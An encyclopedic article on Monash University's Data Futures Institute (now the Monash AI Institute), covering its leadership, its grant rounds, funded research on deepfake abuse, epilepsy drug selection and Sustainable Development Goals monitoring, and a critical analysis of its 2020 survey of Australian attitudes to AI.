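# The Monash Data Futures Institute: AI for social good, ethics and governance

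## What the institute is and who has led it

The Monash Data Futures Institute is a research institute of Monash University, Australia's largest university, in Melbourne. It has been called the Monash AI Institute since 2025. Monash created it to bring together existing work on artificial intelligence (AI) and data science from separate parts of the university, with a central focus on the ethics of AI and its use for social good. Its best-documented activities are small research grants, a national survey of attitudes to AI, and contributions to AI policy. Nearly everything on record about the institute comes from Monash's own publicity, some of it written for donors and business partners, so care is needed to separate what the institute did from what the university's researchers would have done anyway.

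Some terms in that publicity are easy to confuse, and the differences matter for what happened to the institute in 2025. *AI for social good* means using AI on social, humanitarian and environmental problems. *Responsible AI* means building and using AI so that it is fair, transparent, safe and accountable, whatever the problem. *AI governance* covers the laws, standards, institutions and internal rules that direct how people build and use AI. A program that recommends epilepsy treatments serves a social good, but it isn't responsible AI if its makers never checked whether it works as well for women as for men. An insurer can run a fair and transparent fraud detector without aiming at any social good.

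### The founding

The plan for the institute appears in Whittle (2018), *Understanding AI*, an article of 17 September 2018. Jon Whittle, then dean of Monash's Faculty of Information Technology (IT), had told a university summit that Monash would create a Data Futures Institute. It would run teaching programmes that trained data scientists in engineering, law or the arts as well as in programming, and it would have an industry engagement centre with a team to work on firms' problems that AI might solve. Whittle presented ethics partly as a gap in the field, telling the audience that AI and ethics was "a space that hasn't been claimed yet across the world" and that Monash had the expertise to claim it.

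The institute existed by 12 November 2019, when iTWire's *Monash Uni researchers to explore automated decision-making technologies* (2019) quoted Whittle as its co-director. The technology news site's article reproduces Monash University's *Monash researchers to explore automated decision-making technologies in new ARC centre* almost word for word, so the description of the institute is the university's own, but the date is firm. Monash founded the institute in the fourteen months before iTWire's article, most likely in 2019.

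The fullest early account, Monash University's *Monash takes the lead in using AI for social good*, is undated. It mentions a top rating that the Australian Research Council gave Monash for AI "last year", probably in the national assessment that Monash University's *Partnership Prospectus* (2026) cites as the report for 2018–2019. Whittle was also still in office, so the account must date from 2019 or the first half of 2020. It ends by inviting readers to contact the university's donor relations team, which is a reason for caution about its figures.

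### The directors

Two deans, Whittle and Jordan Nash of Science, ran the institute at first while also running their faculties. The arrangement made some sense for an institute that was supposed to belong to no single faculty, but it did not last long. On 4 May 2020, Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, announced that Whittle would become director of Data61, its data science arm (CSIRO, 2020). *Q&A with Professor Jon Whittle, the new director of CSIRO's Data61* (Donnellan, 2020) gives his start date as 27 July. Whittle stayed there until November 2025. In Information Age's *CSIRO's Data61, manufacturing heads quit*, CSIRO executives credit him with leading the creation of the National AI Centre, which now lists the Monash institute in its directory of AI organisations.

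Joanna Batstone came to Monash from IBM in 2020. Her last post there was vice president for innovation in corporate strategy, based in New York, according to the Optimal Ageing Centre's *Prof. Joanna Batstone*. Her brief as director was to connect AI and data science across the university and build lasting ties with industry.

CSIRO called Whittle the "Founding Co-Director", while Monash University's *Monash AI expert honoured with prestigious fellowship* calls Batstone the "inaugural Director", and the university later also used "founding Director" for her. These titles are compatible, because Whittle and Nash were co-directors when the institute opened and Batstone was its first sole director. Whittle and Nash were also deans at the time, and Batstone did most of the work of setting up the institute. When she left the post in 2025, she said she had spent the past four years establishing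 the institute, which fits a start in late 2020 or in 2021. Monash's accounts don't date the handover or Nash's departure.

Under Batstone, the institute also had a research director, Geoff Webb, a professor of data science at Monash. His title comes from a biographical note that the Australasian AI Award published some time after October 2020. Monash University's *People*, the current staff list of the data science and AI department, no longer shows a role for Webb at the institute and lists Markus Wagner as its deputy director for research.

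Shonali Krishnaswamy succeeded Batstone when the name changed. Monash University's announcement, *Monash Faculty of Information Technology welcomes inaugural Associate Dean (Innovation)*, also names her associate dean, with the job of writing the faculty's innovation plan, bringing its research to market and encouraging students to start companies. She had co-founded a company herself, AiDA Technologies in Singapore, whose software automates health insurance claims and checks them for fraud. According to Monash University's *Leadership team*, the software now handles 75 per cent of individual health claims in Singapore, and Amplify Health bought the company in 2023. Before AiDA, she led a team of 70 data scientists and engineers at a Singaporean government research agency.

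Batstone had also spent a career in industry, so the change of director does not necessarily mark a move from scholarship to business. The institute's place in the university did change, and its leadership now sits in one faculty. Deans of two faculties directed it at the start, and CSIRO described it in 2020 as "university-wide". In 2025 the Faculty of IT announced the new director, one of its own associate deans. When Monash University signed an agreement in October 2025 with Firstsource, an Indian business services company, it described the institute as being "at Monash's Faculty of Information Technology". The faculty's 2026 prospectus still describes the institute as connecting researchers across "Monash more broadly", so its network may be as wide as before.

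### What the published figures count

When the institute was founded, Monash said it included academics from all ten faculties and worked in three areas: governance and policy, health sciences, and sustainable development. Whittle named these areas in November 2019, CSIRO repeated them the next year, and the institute's entry with Science and Technology Australia, written after 2022, still lists them. The same entry calls the institute the "gateway" to Monash's AI research. That seems about right, because the researchers mostly belong to departments and faculties, and the institute connects them with one another and with outside partners and funds some of their joint work.

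This makes the institute's size hard to state. According to the founding account, it was "already overseeing more than 200 projects using IT for social good", though only "many" of them used AI. The same account describes the institute as in its early stages, so it cannot have started 200 projects itself, and Monash said it was drawing together existing work. The figure therefore looks like a count of research already under way that the new institute took under its name. Much of that research may have been the Faculty of IT's, since "IT for social good" is also the faculty's motto.

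It is also unclear what overseeing meant. Monash's examples were the use of AI to classify land use from satellite data, which could help the United Nations with its Sustainable Development Goals (the 17 goals for 2030 that member states adopted in 2015), and a search for non-drug treatments for epilepsy. ACS, a professional body for the technology sector, counted Monash among its partners. Its *Monash University Using AI For Good* (2020) repeated the figure in July 2020 but credited the academics with overseeing the 200 projects. ACS's examples were a system to help reduce hospital readmissions and another to monitor suicide nationally. Wray Buntine, a professor in the data science and AI department, led both "under the scope of the institute". Neither ACS nor Monash mentions any money or staff that the institute put into these projects.

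According to the Science and Technology Australia entry, the institute's PhD scholarships and seed grants (small, short grants for pilot studies meant to lead to larger funding) have supported more than 40 interdisciplinary projects. This number is smaller but more informative, because "supported" here means that the institute paid for something.

*We need to think about safe and fair and ethical AI*, Pizzuto's 2023 interview with Batstone, refers to "over 500 researchers at the Monash Data Futures Institute". They cannot all have been employees in the ordinary sense. In 2018 Whittle put the academic staff of the entire Faculty of IT at just over 160, and the data science and AI department now lists about 110 people, including research fellows, adjuncts and some PhD students. To reach 500 one has to count people in medicine, law, business, the arts and elsewhere who had some affiliation with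 the institute. Batstone did stress in the interview that the institute should not talk only to technologists. The figure is a fair measure of how far the network extended, but not of how many people the institute employed or how much research it caused.

Publicity also tends to confuse the institute with related bodies. The Department of Data Science and AI, headed by James Bailey, is an academic department that employs researchers and teaches students. National AI Centre's *Monash AI Institute* credits Monash with the largest AI and data science department in the Asia–Pacific, but this claim describes the department, even though it appears in the institute's entry. The AiLECS Lab (AI for Law Enforcement and Community Safety) is also separate from the institute. It is a joint venture of Monash and Australia's national police agency that researches how to counter child exploitation, detect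 illegal firearms and assemble datasets ethically. Its co-director, Campbell Wilson, is a member of the department, and the prospectus describes the lab's field separately from the institute.

Sometimes the connection is looser still. The November 2019 article covered a new national research centre on automated decision-making, based at RMIT, another Melbourne university, with A$31.8 million in government funding. Monash researchers were to lead parts of the centre. The institute contributed a quotation from Whittle, who said the centre's focus on ethical decision-making was close to the institute's philosophy.

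### New aims since 2025

The institute's most recent statement of purpose, Monash University's home page for it, *Monash AI Institute*, as of June 2026, lists four aims. The institute aims to foster interdisciplinary research through cross-faculty PhD programmes and large collaborations, and to turn research into products and methods that firms can use. It also aims to train students, professionals and entrepreneurs through masterclasses and practical courses, and to support entrepreneurship through incubators for AI start-ups and help in preparing for investors.

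This looks closer to the 2018 plan than to the founding account. The founding account's three areas of work and social good are gone, while teaching and an industry centre, the two things Whittle promised before the institute existed, are prominent again. Entrepreneurship is the new part, and it already has funding. Lab Online's *AI and deep-tech research program receives $400K grant* (2026) reported that the institute and a partner firm, Illume Ventures, won a grant of A$400,000 from the state of Victoria in June 2026. The grant pays for four ten-week courses over two years. They are to teach at least 80 researchers and founders skills that laboratories do not usually teach, such as finding customers, protecting intellectual property and preparing for a funding round.

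The Monash AI Alliance, a membership programme for organisations that want to use AI, serves both the industry and training aims. According to the National AI Centre, members get masterclasses, strategic advice and networking events, and can take on PhD students through funded internships. The centre's entry doesn't include a price or the number of members, so the programme's size is hard to judge. The Faculty of IT offers similar internships in its own prospectus, with firms able to fund a PhD candidate to work at the company for three to six months.

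When the institute was founded, ethics was supposed to be part of its work. Monash said then that AI had no universally accepted ethical guidelines and that the institute was "boldly stepping into this void". Whittle pointed to a system in American courtrooms that predicted reoffending and had an inbuilt bias against ethnic minorities, and said Monash was taking a leading role in developing ethical and regulatory guidelines. Neither he nor the university named a guideline that the institute had written, so this was at best a clear statement of intent. The institute's 2026 home page mentions neither ethics nor governance.

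The page is short and marked as a work in progress, so not much should be read into it. The language of social good, ethics and responsibility survives elsewhere. Monash's announcement of the new name included the phrase "data-driven change for social good", and the 2026 prospectus offers partners projects "combining the technical, social and ethical". The Firstsource agreement promises "responsible" solutions, and the National AI Centre's entry describes the institute as helping organisations adopt AI responsibly. But in these last two, responsibility is a quality expected of the product or the customer, not research into what responsible AI requires or which rules a government should make. Monash University's general AI page, also from June 2026, presents the responsible and ethical use of AI as the ambition of the whole university, while its paragraph on the institute covers only research,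 industry, training and entrepreneurship. Governance and policy, once listed first among the institute's three areas, no longer appears as an area of its work in any of these descriptions.

Monash University's *AI strategy and readiness* describes an Artificial Intelligence Steering Committee under the university's chief analytics officer, Behrooz Hassani-Mahmooei. The committee is writing the strategy for Monash's own use of AI in teaching, research and administration. It works with a self-assessment framework in which governance means principles of responsible use, internal policies, compliance with outside law, clear decision-making and risk management. The institute's founders had wanted to change governance and policy outside the university, and nothing in the committee's brief suggests that it has taken over that task.

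## Three research projects the institute funded

### The grant rounds

The institute's grants are the easiest part of its work to trace, because they went to named researchers for named projects. It ran the first round with the Monash Sustainable Development Institute, a separate institute at the university. According to Monash University's *$1.5m for interdisciplinary researchers in AI, data and sustainability*, the round gave A$1.5 million to 14 projects, six through major grants and eight through seed grants. There were more than 80 applicants, so at most 17.5 per cent succeeded. The average grant was about A$107,000, though the major grants were presumably well above that and the seed grants well below. Monash doesn't give the average for either type or say how much each institute paid. The announcement is undated, but the round was probably in 2020, when one of the major projects started.

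The winning projects included studies of drug-resistant bacteria, flood risk on an Indonesian river, robots in public places and Australian attitudes to AI, the last through a seed grant to the education researcher Neil Selwyn. Every project involved at least two faculties or institutes. Five of the 14 did not involve the Faculty of IT, which suggests that the institute was, at this stage, more than a way for that faculty to fund its own work.

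A second round, for seed grants only, followed in 2021. *Do epilepsy patients accept clinicians using machine learning to support decision making?* (Piccenna, 2021) reported in August that 15 teams had won grants. Only one grant's amount was published, A$49,420. If that was typical, the round cost about A$740,000.

The PhD scholarships are harder to date. The two known rounds account for at most 29 of the more than 40 projects in Science and Technology Australia's entry, so at least a dozen must have come from scholarships or other rounds.

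A grant of A$50,000 or A$100,000 pays for some interviews or part of a researcher's salary. Established researchers combine such grants with other money, and their publications often draw on several sources. This makes it much easier to show that the institute funded a project than which findings it paid for.

### Deepfakes and sexual abuse

Asher Flynn, a criminologist at Monash, led the major project on deepfakes, which are images, videos or sound recordings made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Flynn studies their use in sexual abuse. An abuser may put a person's face on a naked body, or run an ordinary photo through a "nudify" app, which replaces the clothes with a generated body. Flynn's group counts it as abuse to make such an image without the person's consent, to share it, or to threaten to do either.

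*Disrupting and preventing deepfake abuse* (2021), a book chapter on Australian criminal law, examines whether the law is keeping pace with deepfakes and recommends several kinds of response alongside prosecution. It traces the first well-known amateur examples to late 2017, when a Reddit user posted pornographic videos with the faces of female celebrities. Its main concern is that abusers no longer need any relationship with their victims, which greatly increases the number of possible abusers and targets. Someone who shares a real intimate picture must first have one, and is often a former partner, whereas a deepfake can be made from a photograph on a social media profile.

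The chapter is the most likely direct product of the institute's grant. Its title is nearly the same as the project's, "Disrupting and preventing deepfakes", and it also examines how to respond to the abuse. Monash's catalogue entry for the chapter does not credit the institute, but Flynn's Monash University profile does list the Data Futures Institute as the project's funder from 2020 to 2024, with Jonathan Clough and Campbell Wilson, the co-director of the AiLECS Lab, as partners.

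The group's figures on how common the abuse is come from a survey that the institute almost certainly did not pay for. *Deepfakes and Digitally Altered Imagery Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2022) covers the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues) later summarised the finding that over 14 per cent of 6,109 respondents said someone had made, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered sexual image of them, and around 8 per cent admitted doing this to someone else. But *Whether of politicians, pop stars or teenage girls, sexualized deepfakes* (Powell, Scott and colleagues, 2024) dates the survey to 2019, before the institute's project began. Flynn was then also working on a "revenge pornography" project funded by the Australian Research Council, the government's main funder of research outside medicine. The council is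 a likelier source of the survey's funding, though the institute's grant could still have helped with the analysis.

The 14 per cent figure covers any digitally altered sexual image, including crude edits made without AI, and includes threats as well as images that have spread. It therefore overstates how many people were victims of deepfakes in the strict sense in 2019. It is also too old to be much of a guide to the present, when the tools are far better and easier to find.

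Men were more likely than women to report being victims. Reports were also more common among young people, people with disabilities affecting movement or communication, and lesbian, gay and bisexual people. The finding about men contrasts with counts by the firm Sensity AI, cited by Powell and colleagues, in which 90 to 95 per cent of deepfake videos online were non-consensual pornography and about 90 per cent of those showed women. The survey asked people about their own lives, so it could pick up images that were shared among friends and never reached a public website.

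Flynn and colleagues found several such cases when they interviewed ten perpetrators and fifteen victims in Australia in June 2024. One man had made sexual images of male friends for their buck's parties and printed some on T-shirts. Another had mocked a friend for seeming gay. Both described it as a joke and did it partly for the approval of other men. Men who targeted women also sought approval, but sometimes as much for the skill of the fake as for its sexual content. Seven of the ten perpetrators had also shared real intimate images without consent.

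Both perpetrators and victims described revenge as a motive, usually after a break-up or a rejection. One man had sent fakes of a former partner, who was also his employee, to WhatsApp groups at their workplace and to a group that included her adult daughter. Four victims had met someone online who then demanded payment to keep fake images private, but no perpetrator mentioned money. Only perpetrators mentioned curiosity about what the software could do, and it was rarely the whole explanation, since all ten had shared the images as well as made them.

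None of the ten had faced a legal penalty. Three victims tried to report the abuse to the police, who took no action beyond advising one to change their phone number and another to delete the photo. Sharing such images was already a crime in most Australian states and territories, so the problem was enforcement more than the law. The researchers still want governments to consider making it a crime to create, threaten to create or possess the images, but they put as much weight on the supply of tools. People found nudify apps through ordinary searches and saw them advertised on social media, and the researchers want both regulated.

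The interviews are good evidence about motives but weak evidence about how common each motive is, because the sample was small, a recruitment company found the participants in its database, and people who volunteer to discuss their own abuse of others are unlikely to be typical. The study was funded by a different grant. Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse* credits the Australian Research Council, which is funding Flynn's current project on deepfakes in three countries from 2023 to 2027.

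Other recent work supports the concern about supply and attitudes. Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* uses data on thousands of model variants that anyone can download from two popular websites. Science and Technology in Policing's *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes* reports that about a quarter of 1,700 respondents in England and Wales accepted or felt neutral about viewing, making, sharing or selling sexual deepfakes of people who had not consented. Combining the two groups makes the figure more alarming than it might otherwise be, though neutrality about a sexual offence is still concerning. Eaton, Scott and colleagues (2025), the team behind the Australian interviews, also ran an experiment with 1,925 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, varying the victim's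 race and gender to study how people judge blame and harm.

The institute seems to deserve some of the credit for this. Its grant came before deepfakes were a major political issue, and brought a criminologist together with specialists from IT and law. They have continued to collaborate, and Flynn and Clough now jointly supervise a doctoral thesis on preventing deepfakes. The grant may also have helped Flynn win the larger one that followed. But Flynn had been working on image-based abuse with outside funding since 2015, and would have been a strong candidate without the institute's grant.

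### Choosing a drug for epilepsy

The 2021 epilepsy grant was smaller and funded work on a narrower question. Doctors can prescribe more than 20 drugs to prevent seizures, but they have no reliable way to tell which will work for a given patient. They choose one, wait, and try another if the seizures continue. The usual goal is twelve months without a seizure, so a wrong first choice can delay effective treatment for a long time and affect the patient's driving, work and mental health.

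Patrick Kwan, a neurologist at Monash, and several colleagues had developed a clinical decision support tool to advise clinicians on this choice. It uses machine learning to find patterns in the records of past patients and predict how a new patient will respond. The grant was to study what makes patients and clinicians accept or reject such a tool, which matters because an accurate prediction doesn't help if the neurologist ignores it or the patient won't take the drug.

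The team included two philosophers from the Faculty of Arts, Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, and planned an *ethical impact assessment* alongside the research on acceptance. Both helped because people who have built a tool have an interest in finding that others accept it. In general, such an assessment begins by setting out what a technology will do and whom it will affect. The assessors then work through the possible harms, ideally with the people concerned. They might consider who is to blame for a bad recommendation, or whether the tool works worse for some groups. Finally, they propose changes or safeguards while the design can still change. Piccenna's announcement names the method but not the version the team chose.

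The other method was *participatory design*, in which the people a study concerns help to shape it. The same group used it in later work, *Acceptance of Machine Learning for Medication Selection in Epilepsy* (Smith, Reeder and colleagues, 2026), to develop a questionnaire measuring whether people accept the tool during a clinical trial. The researchers started from a standard questionnaire on the acceptance of technology and from earlier interviews with patients. Neurologists and people with epilepsy on the project team advised splitting the questionnaire in two, and the team cut topics that made little sense for patients, such as price and habit. Then 22 people with epilepsy and 10 neurologists reviewed the drafts online, and 10 of the patients saw important gaps. Reviewers asked about trust, the risk of harm, and what happens when the doctor and the software disagree, and the researchers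 added questions on trust and risk.

The exercise changed the questionnaire, but less than it might have. The questionnaire asks neurologists whether they trusted the software's recommendation, and patients whether they trusted their doctor to decide well while using the software. One patient had wanted to know how much influence the software would have compared with the doctor and the patient, but the final version has no direct question about that.

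Reeder and colleagues came closest to addressing the question in the grant. They interviewed nine people with epilepsy and nine neurologists, and held a focus group with five people diagnosed within the past year. Both groups liked the idea of a tool that might improve the choice of a first drug, but only if a clinician kept oversight and authority. They pointed out that the choice depends on many factors. Patients stressed trust and openness in their relationship with the doctor.

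The researchers question this support because it rested on three assumptions they call controversial: that the software would only ever advise, that it would free up time for longer conversations, and that it could explain its advice. If a tool is known to choose better than neurologists do, a neurologist who overrules it takes a legal and professional risk, so the advice starts to look like an instruction. A hospital can use the time saved to book more patients. Many machine learning models give predictions without reasons that a patient could follow. People who agree to the tool on these assumptions may not get what they agreed to.

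The questionnaire study fits the grant closely in subject and methods, and Reeder was on the funded team. But its abstract names no funder, and its responses date from mid-2023, after the twelve-month grant should have ended, so the link remains a guess. The link is weaker for an earlier study, *Experience of waiting for seizure freedom and perception of machine learning technologies* (2023), in which Reeder, Foster and two colleagues interviewed working-age adults who had been in treatment for less than four years. In Monash University's *Study delivers insights for decision treatment support*, which doesn't mention the institute, Reeder said that patients were open to machine learning and that most wanted to know more and to take part in the decision. Reeder, Foster and Kwan had also published a conference abstract on the same subject, *A time of confusion and vulnerability* (2021), within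 three months of the grant's announcement, so that research was probably under way before the money arrived.

A trial is now testing whether the tool works. Thom, Chang and colleagues set out the design in a 2025 protocol, *Personalised selection of medication for newly diagnosed adult epilepsy*. The software, EpiMD, takes in clinical details and the written reports of brain scans and of recordings of the brain's electrical activity. It then picks whichever of seven drugs gives the patient the highest predicted chance of twelve months without a seizure. The researchers planned to recruit at least 234 patients at 14 Australian centres between February 2024 and February 2026. Neither the patients nor the people assessing them would know who was in which group.

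The protocol describes a filter that the researchers added after talking to doctors at the trial sites. It stops EpiMD from recommending sodium valproate to women aged 18 to 45, because the drug can harm a fetus. EpiMD ranks drugs only by their chance of stopping seizures, so without the filter it could recommend valproate to these women. This supports what the neurologists said in the interviews. Neurologists also weigh other dangers that the ranking leaves out.

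Smith and colleagues described the trial as still under way in September 2026. If recruitment kept to its timetable, the last patients will not complete their twelve months until early 2027, so it is not yet known whether EpiMD chooses better than a neurologist alone. The Australian Epilepsy Project, a large research platform that uses AI for clinical decisions, has published its own guidelines in *Toward Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (2025), partly out of concern about the harm AI could do in medicine.

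### Monitoring the Sustainable Development Goals

Rob Raven, a professor at the Monash Sustainable Development Institute, led another major project from the first round, which was to use AI to monitor progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals. Governments measure that progress mainly with surveys, censuses and administrative records, which are slow and expensive to collect. The figures often arrive too late to guide a decision, or cover a whole country when the decision concerns one town.

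Monash University's *AI for better governance* describes a closely related programme, with Raven as its first contact and Geoff Webb as the contact for the Data Futures Institute. The Faculty of IT and a Monash initiative on governance and policy were also partners. The page is undated, but it lists an interim dean of IT, so it must date from after Whittle left in mid-2020. It doesn't mention Raven's grant, and the programme may have had a separate budget.

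The programme's tools were meant to shorten the time between collecting data and using it, fill gaps in the data, break figures down to smaller areas or convert them to different scales, and forecast what would happen next. The team organised the work around the 17 goals because together they cover most of what a government does. In the long run, it hoped to support monitoring and forecasting in every area of policy, in Australia and elsewhere. It planned a survey and interviews to learn which data and functions public officials needed, followed by a workshop where they could try prototypes. The programme page describes nothing beyond prototypes and includes an appeal to philanthropists for money to build the tools, so it is best read as a plan.

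The plan is attractive in that it starts from what officials need, whereas many such projects start from what a model can do. It has less detail on how anyone would know when the tools were wrong. Monash promised "more accurate, consistent and complete data", but a tool that is fast, consistent and usually right can still give a government a badly wrong figure.

In an invented example, a model uses satellite images to classify plots of forest as standing or cleared, and gets 95 per cent of each kind right. If 200 of 10,000 plots, or 2 per cent, are really cleared, the model correctly flags 190 of them but also wrongly flags 490 of the other 9,800. The government's dashboard therefore shows 680 cleared plots, or 6.8 per cent, which is more than three times the true figure, and nearly three in four of the flagged plots are still forest. If clearing then doubled to 4 per cent, the dashboard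 would show 8.6 per cent, a rise of only about a quarter.

Statisticians can correct for such errors if they know how often the model makes them. This requires someone to visit or inspect a sample of plots in each region, since a model that does well in one kind of forest may do badly in another. Estimates of poverty, health or schooling need the same kind of checking. Automated estimates would help most in places with the fewest reliable records, but their errors are also hardest to detect there. The tools would therefore reduce the slow, labour-intensive data collection that the programme aimed to replace, but governments would still need some of it to check the results.

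## A national survey of Australian attitudes to AI

Neil Selwyn used his seed grant to survey Australians' attitudes to AI with Beatriz Gallo Cordoba, Mark Andrejevic and Liz Campbell, colleagues from education, media studies and law. This is the research easiest to credit to the institute, because the institute both funded it and published the results under its own name. The report was out by 1 September 2020, when *Understandings of GMO and AI* (2020), a post on a law blog, quoted its main findings.

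Monash University said in its press release, *Aussies supportive, but sketchy, about role of AI in society*, that the institute had "commissioned" the report. The repository record for Selwyn, Gallo Cordoba and colleagues (2020) instead lists an interdisciplinary research grant, which fits a study that the researchers proposed themselves. The institute funded the survey but probably did not design it.

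### The sample and the questionnaire

WhereTo Research ran the survey from 1 to 24 April 2020. The 2,019 respondents were adults eligible to vote in Australia, drawn from the Online Research Unit's panel of people who have agreed to take surveys. *AI for social good?* (Selwyn, Gallo Cordoba and colleagues, 2020) describes the sample as broadly representative in gender, region and socio-economic status. Its age profile was not representative, so anyone using the data has to give more weight to answers from under-represented age groups and less to those from over-represented ones.

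The questionnaire had 73 items in seven sections. Respondents first answered questions about themselves, then said how far they supported the development of AI. The other sections covered AI for social good, challenges such as privacy and fairness, confidence in the organisations that develop and manage AI, expectations of future AI, and hopes for AI and society. Four sections used questions adapted from a US survey that Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Executive summary*, the polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 for the centre, which was then at the University of Oxford.

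### What Australians answered

Nearly nine in ten respondents had heard of AI, but just over a quarter said they knew "a fair bit" or "a lot" about it. Those who did were most likely to have computing expertise, to be aged 18 to 24, or to live in a household that spoke a language other than English. When asked what AI was, people most often talked about robots taking on work or taking over the world. Many others gave answers closer to a textbook definition, such as computers that learn from data.

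By the end of the questionnaire, 63.5 per cent of respondents somewhat or strongly supported the development of AI and 12 per cent opposed it. More, 69.4 per cent, agreed that AI would do more social good than social harm. People were most hopeful about medicine, and also strongly supported using AI on environmental problems and in crises. Support was notably lower for only one use, making films, books, music or art. The most common fears were surveillance, the loss of privacy, and deliberate misuse by governments and companies.

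Respondents had most confidence in CSIRO and university researchers to develop AI in the public's interest, and least in Amazon and Facebook. Selwyn and colleagues suggested that the trusted bodies should take prominent public roles in overseeing AI. As university researchers, they had an interest in this conclusion, but American respondents had given similar answers, trusting university researchers most and Facebook least.

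The most quoted result is that 87.3 per cent wanted a new regulator. ACS's *What Australians really think of AI* gives the exact statement as being that Australia requires a new body "to govern and promote responsible innovation in the area of AI". This is easy to agree with, because it mentions no cost and could appeal both to people who want strict limits on AI companies and to people who want a bigger AI industry. The figure is good evidence that few Australians opposed a regulator, but weaker evidence about what they wanted it to do.

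### The figure for human extinction

Selwyn and colleagues reported that 5.1 per cent of respondents saw the development of high-level machine intelligence as "extremely bad" and/or possibly "leading to human extinction". The press release misreported this as just over 5 per cent saying that the technology "would lead to human extinction".

The mistake is easier to see in the American questionnaire, reproduced in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix B*. Respondents had to suppose that high-level machine intelligence could be developed one day and rate how good or bad its overall long-run effect on humanity would be. The worst of the five ratings was "Extremely bad, possibly human extinction". The Australian report uses nearly the same words, so its 5.1 per cent is almost certainly the share who chose this single option.

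Respondents who expected a terrible future that humanity would survive also had to choose this answer, so the figure is an upper limit on how many expected extinction. More may have thought extinction possible, since someone could see a small chance of it and still expect AI to do good on balance.

The Center for the Governance of AI's *High-level machine intelligence* defines the term as existing when machines can do "almost all tasks that are economically relevant today" better than the median human at each, leaving aside tasks that law or custom reserves for people, such as jury service. The centre notes that many people would call this human-level AI. The Australian report's summary of the result refers to AI "capable of exceeding human intelligence", which makes the technology sound more extreme than this definition does.

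### Did information change people's minds?

Selwyn and colleagues asked people whether they supported AI, then asked again after they had worked through the rest of the questionnaire, which included examples and further information. Of those opposed at the start, 43 per cent were neutral or supportive by the end.

Selwyn and Gallo Cordoba made this result central to a later journal article, *Australian public understandings of artificial intelligence* (2022). They argue that most people think they know little about AI, but many have a plausible basic idea of it, and many will reconsider their opinions when they learn more and think the issues through. The pattern was much the same whatever people's politics, income or social class. Selwyn and Gallo Cordoba conclude that the findings support public education about AI.

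The 43 per cent shift was within a small group, the respondents who had originally opposed AI. At the end, 12 per cent of the whole sample opposed AI, including the 57 per cent of original opponents who had not moved. The original opponents therefore made up at most 21 per cent of the sample, and those who stopped opposing AI at most 9 per cent.

The change in opposition also depends on how many people became opposed. Suppose, to invent a starting figure, that 150 of every 1,000 people were opposed at first. If 65 of them moved to neutral or supportive and 35 others became opposed, opposition would fall by only three points, to 12 per cent, even though more than two-fifths of the original opponents had changed their minds. Overall support may have barely changed either. Isbanner and colleagues, another Australian research team, cite the Monash survey's support figure as 62.4 per cent. If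 this is the answer from the start of the questionnaire, support rose by about one point.

Some people also change their answer because they had no firm opinion the first time. To separate this from the effect of information, researchers would have to give the examples and explanations to a random half of the respondents and compare the two halves. Without that comparison, the result shows that many opinions about AI were loosely held, but not that learning about AI makes people like it.

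The case for education doesn't depend on that, however. Selwyn argued in the press release that people imagine powerful forms of AI and overlook the ordinary ones around them, such as search engines. The American respondents also overlooked ordinary uses. When asked which technologies use AI, 63 per cent chose virtual assistants such as Siri, but only 36 per cent chose Google Search and 28 per cent chose Netflix or Amazon recommendations. People who don't know where AI is already in use can't say much about how it should be governed, whether they support it or not. This is also a reason to be careful with the 63.5 per cent figure, because it partly reflects loosely held opinions, which can change quickly.

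### Testing the level of support

People who join online panels may differ from those who don't, and weighting by age does not correct for differences in education. In the US survey, 57 per cent of people with a four-year degree supported AI development, against 29 per cent of those with no education beyond high school, so a panel with too many graduates could substantially overstate the country's support for AI. YouGov matched its US sample on education as well as age, gender and race, according to the Center for the Governance of AI's *Appendix A*.

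*The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services* (Isbanner, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2022) provides a good check on the Monash figure. Its survey put the same American question to 4,448 Australians between 16 and 29 March 2020, just before Monash's fieldwork. More than half of the respondents came from a probability sample, which did not depend on people volunteering for an online panel. The rest came from a panel, and the researchers used education, health and habits such as television streaming to adjust their answers into line with the first group's. They estimated that 60.3 per cent of Australians supported the development of AI and 13.4 per cent opposed it. Monash's use of a panel seems to have inflated its figure for support by a few percentage points at most.

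The questionnaire's focus on good causes is a bigger problem, because a person who supports AI for medicine may mainly be supporting better medicine. Isbanner and colleagues asked about particular systems and described a drawback along with each benefit, and support was much lower. Medical AI that would cause doctors to lose skills was supported by 27 per cent and opposed by 48.3 per cent. Support was 29.1 per cent for a hospital system whose recommendations doctors could not explain, and 38.9 per cent for software that checked some welfare recipients twice as often because it rated them high-risk. The most popular of the six systems, which gave better care to patients who shared their health records, had 42.3 per cent support.

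These answers are consistent with the 63.5 per cent figure. Australians in 2020 liked the general idea of AI, but less so when they had to give something up for it. A government would have been badly mistaken to take the Monash result as permission to put AI into hospitals or welfare offices.

### The comparison with the United States

In its press release, Monash also compared Australian support of 63 per cent with American support of 41 per cent, and said that nearly half of Australians, but only 31 per cent of Americans, supported high-level machine intelligence. The surveys were almost two years apart, so the differences could reflect timing as well as country. Monash's fieldwork also took place in the first weeks of Australia's pandemic restrictions, when people may have been unusually favourable towards science.

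The order of the questions differed too. The 63 per cent comes from people who had finished the questionnaire, including its section on social good. The Americans answered near the start, after reading a short definition of AI and five examples of its use. The Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI* explains that before reading these, they had rated the likelihood and impact of five global risks drawn from a list that included weapons of mass destruction and harmful AI, which was hardly a neutral introduction.

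Even so, the gap is large enough that Australians in early 2020 were probably more favourable to AI than Americans had been in mid-2018. Isbanner and colleagues found almost as much support as the Monash survey did, with a different questionnaire. More Americans were undecided, but the gap remains among people who took a side, with about 84 per cent in favour in the Monash survey and 65 per cent in the American one. Two surveys at different dates can't show whether this was a lasting national difference.

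### Later Australian surveys

Survey questions about AI have varied widely since 2020, and by 2023 the technology had changed too. *AI Adoption in Australia* (2026), by ANU researchers working with Google, describes how generative AI went rapidly from a niche technology to a widely recognised and increasingly used tool. Most of Monash's respondents had never knowingly used the technology they were judging.

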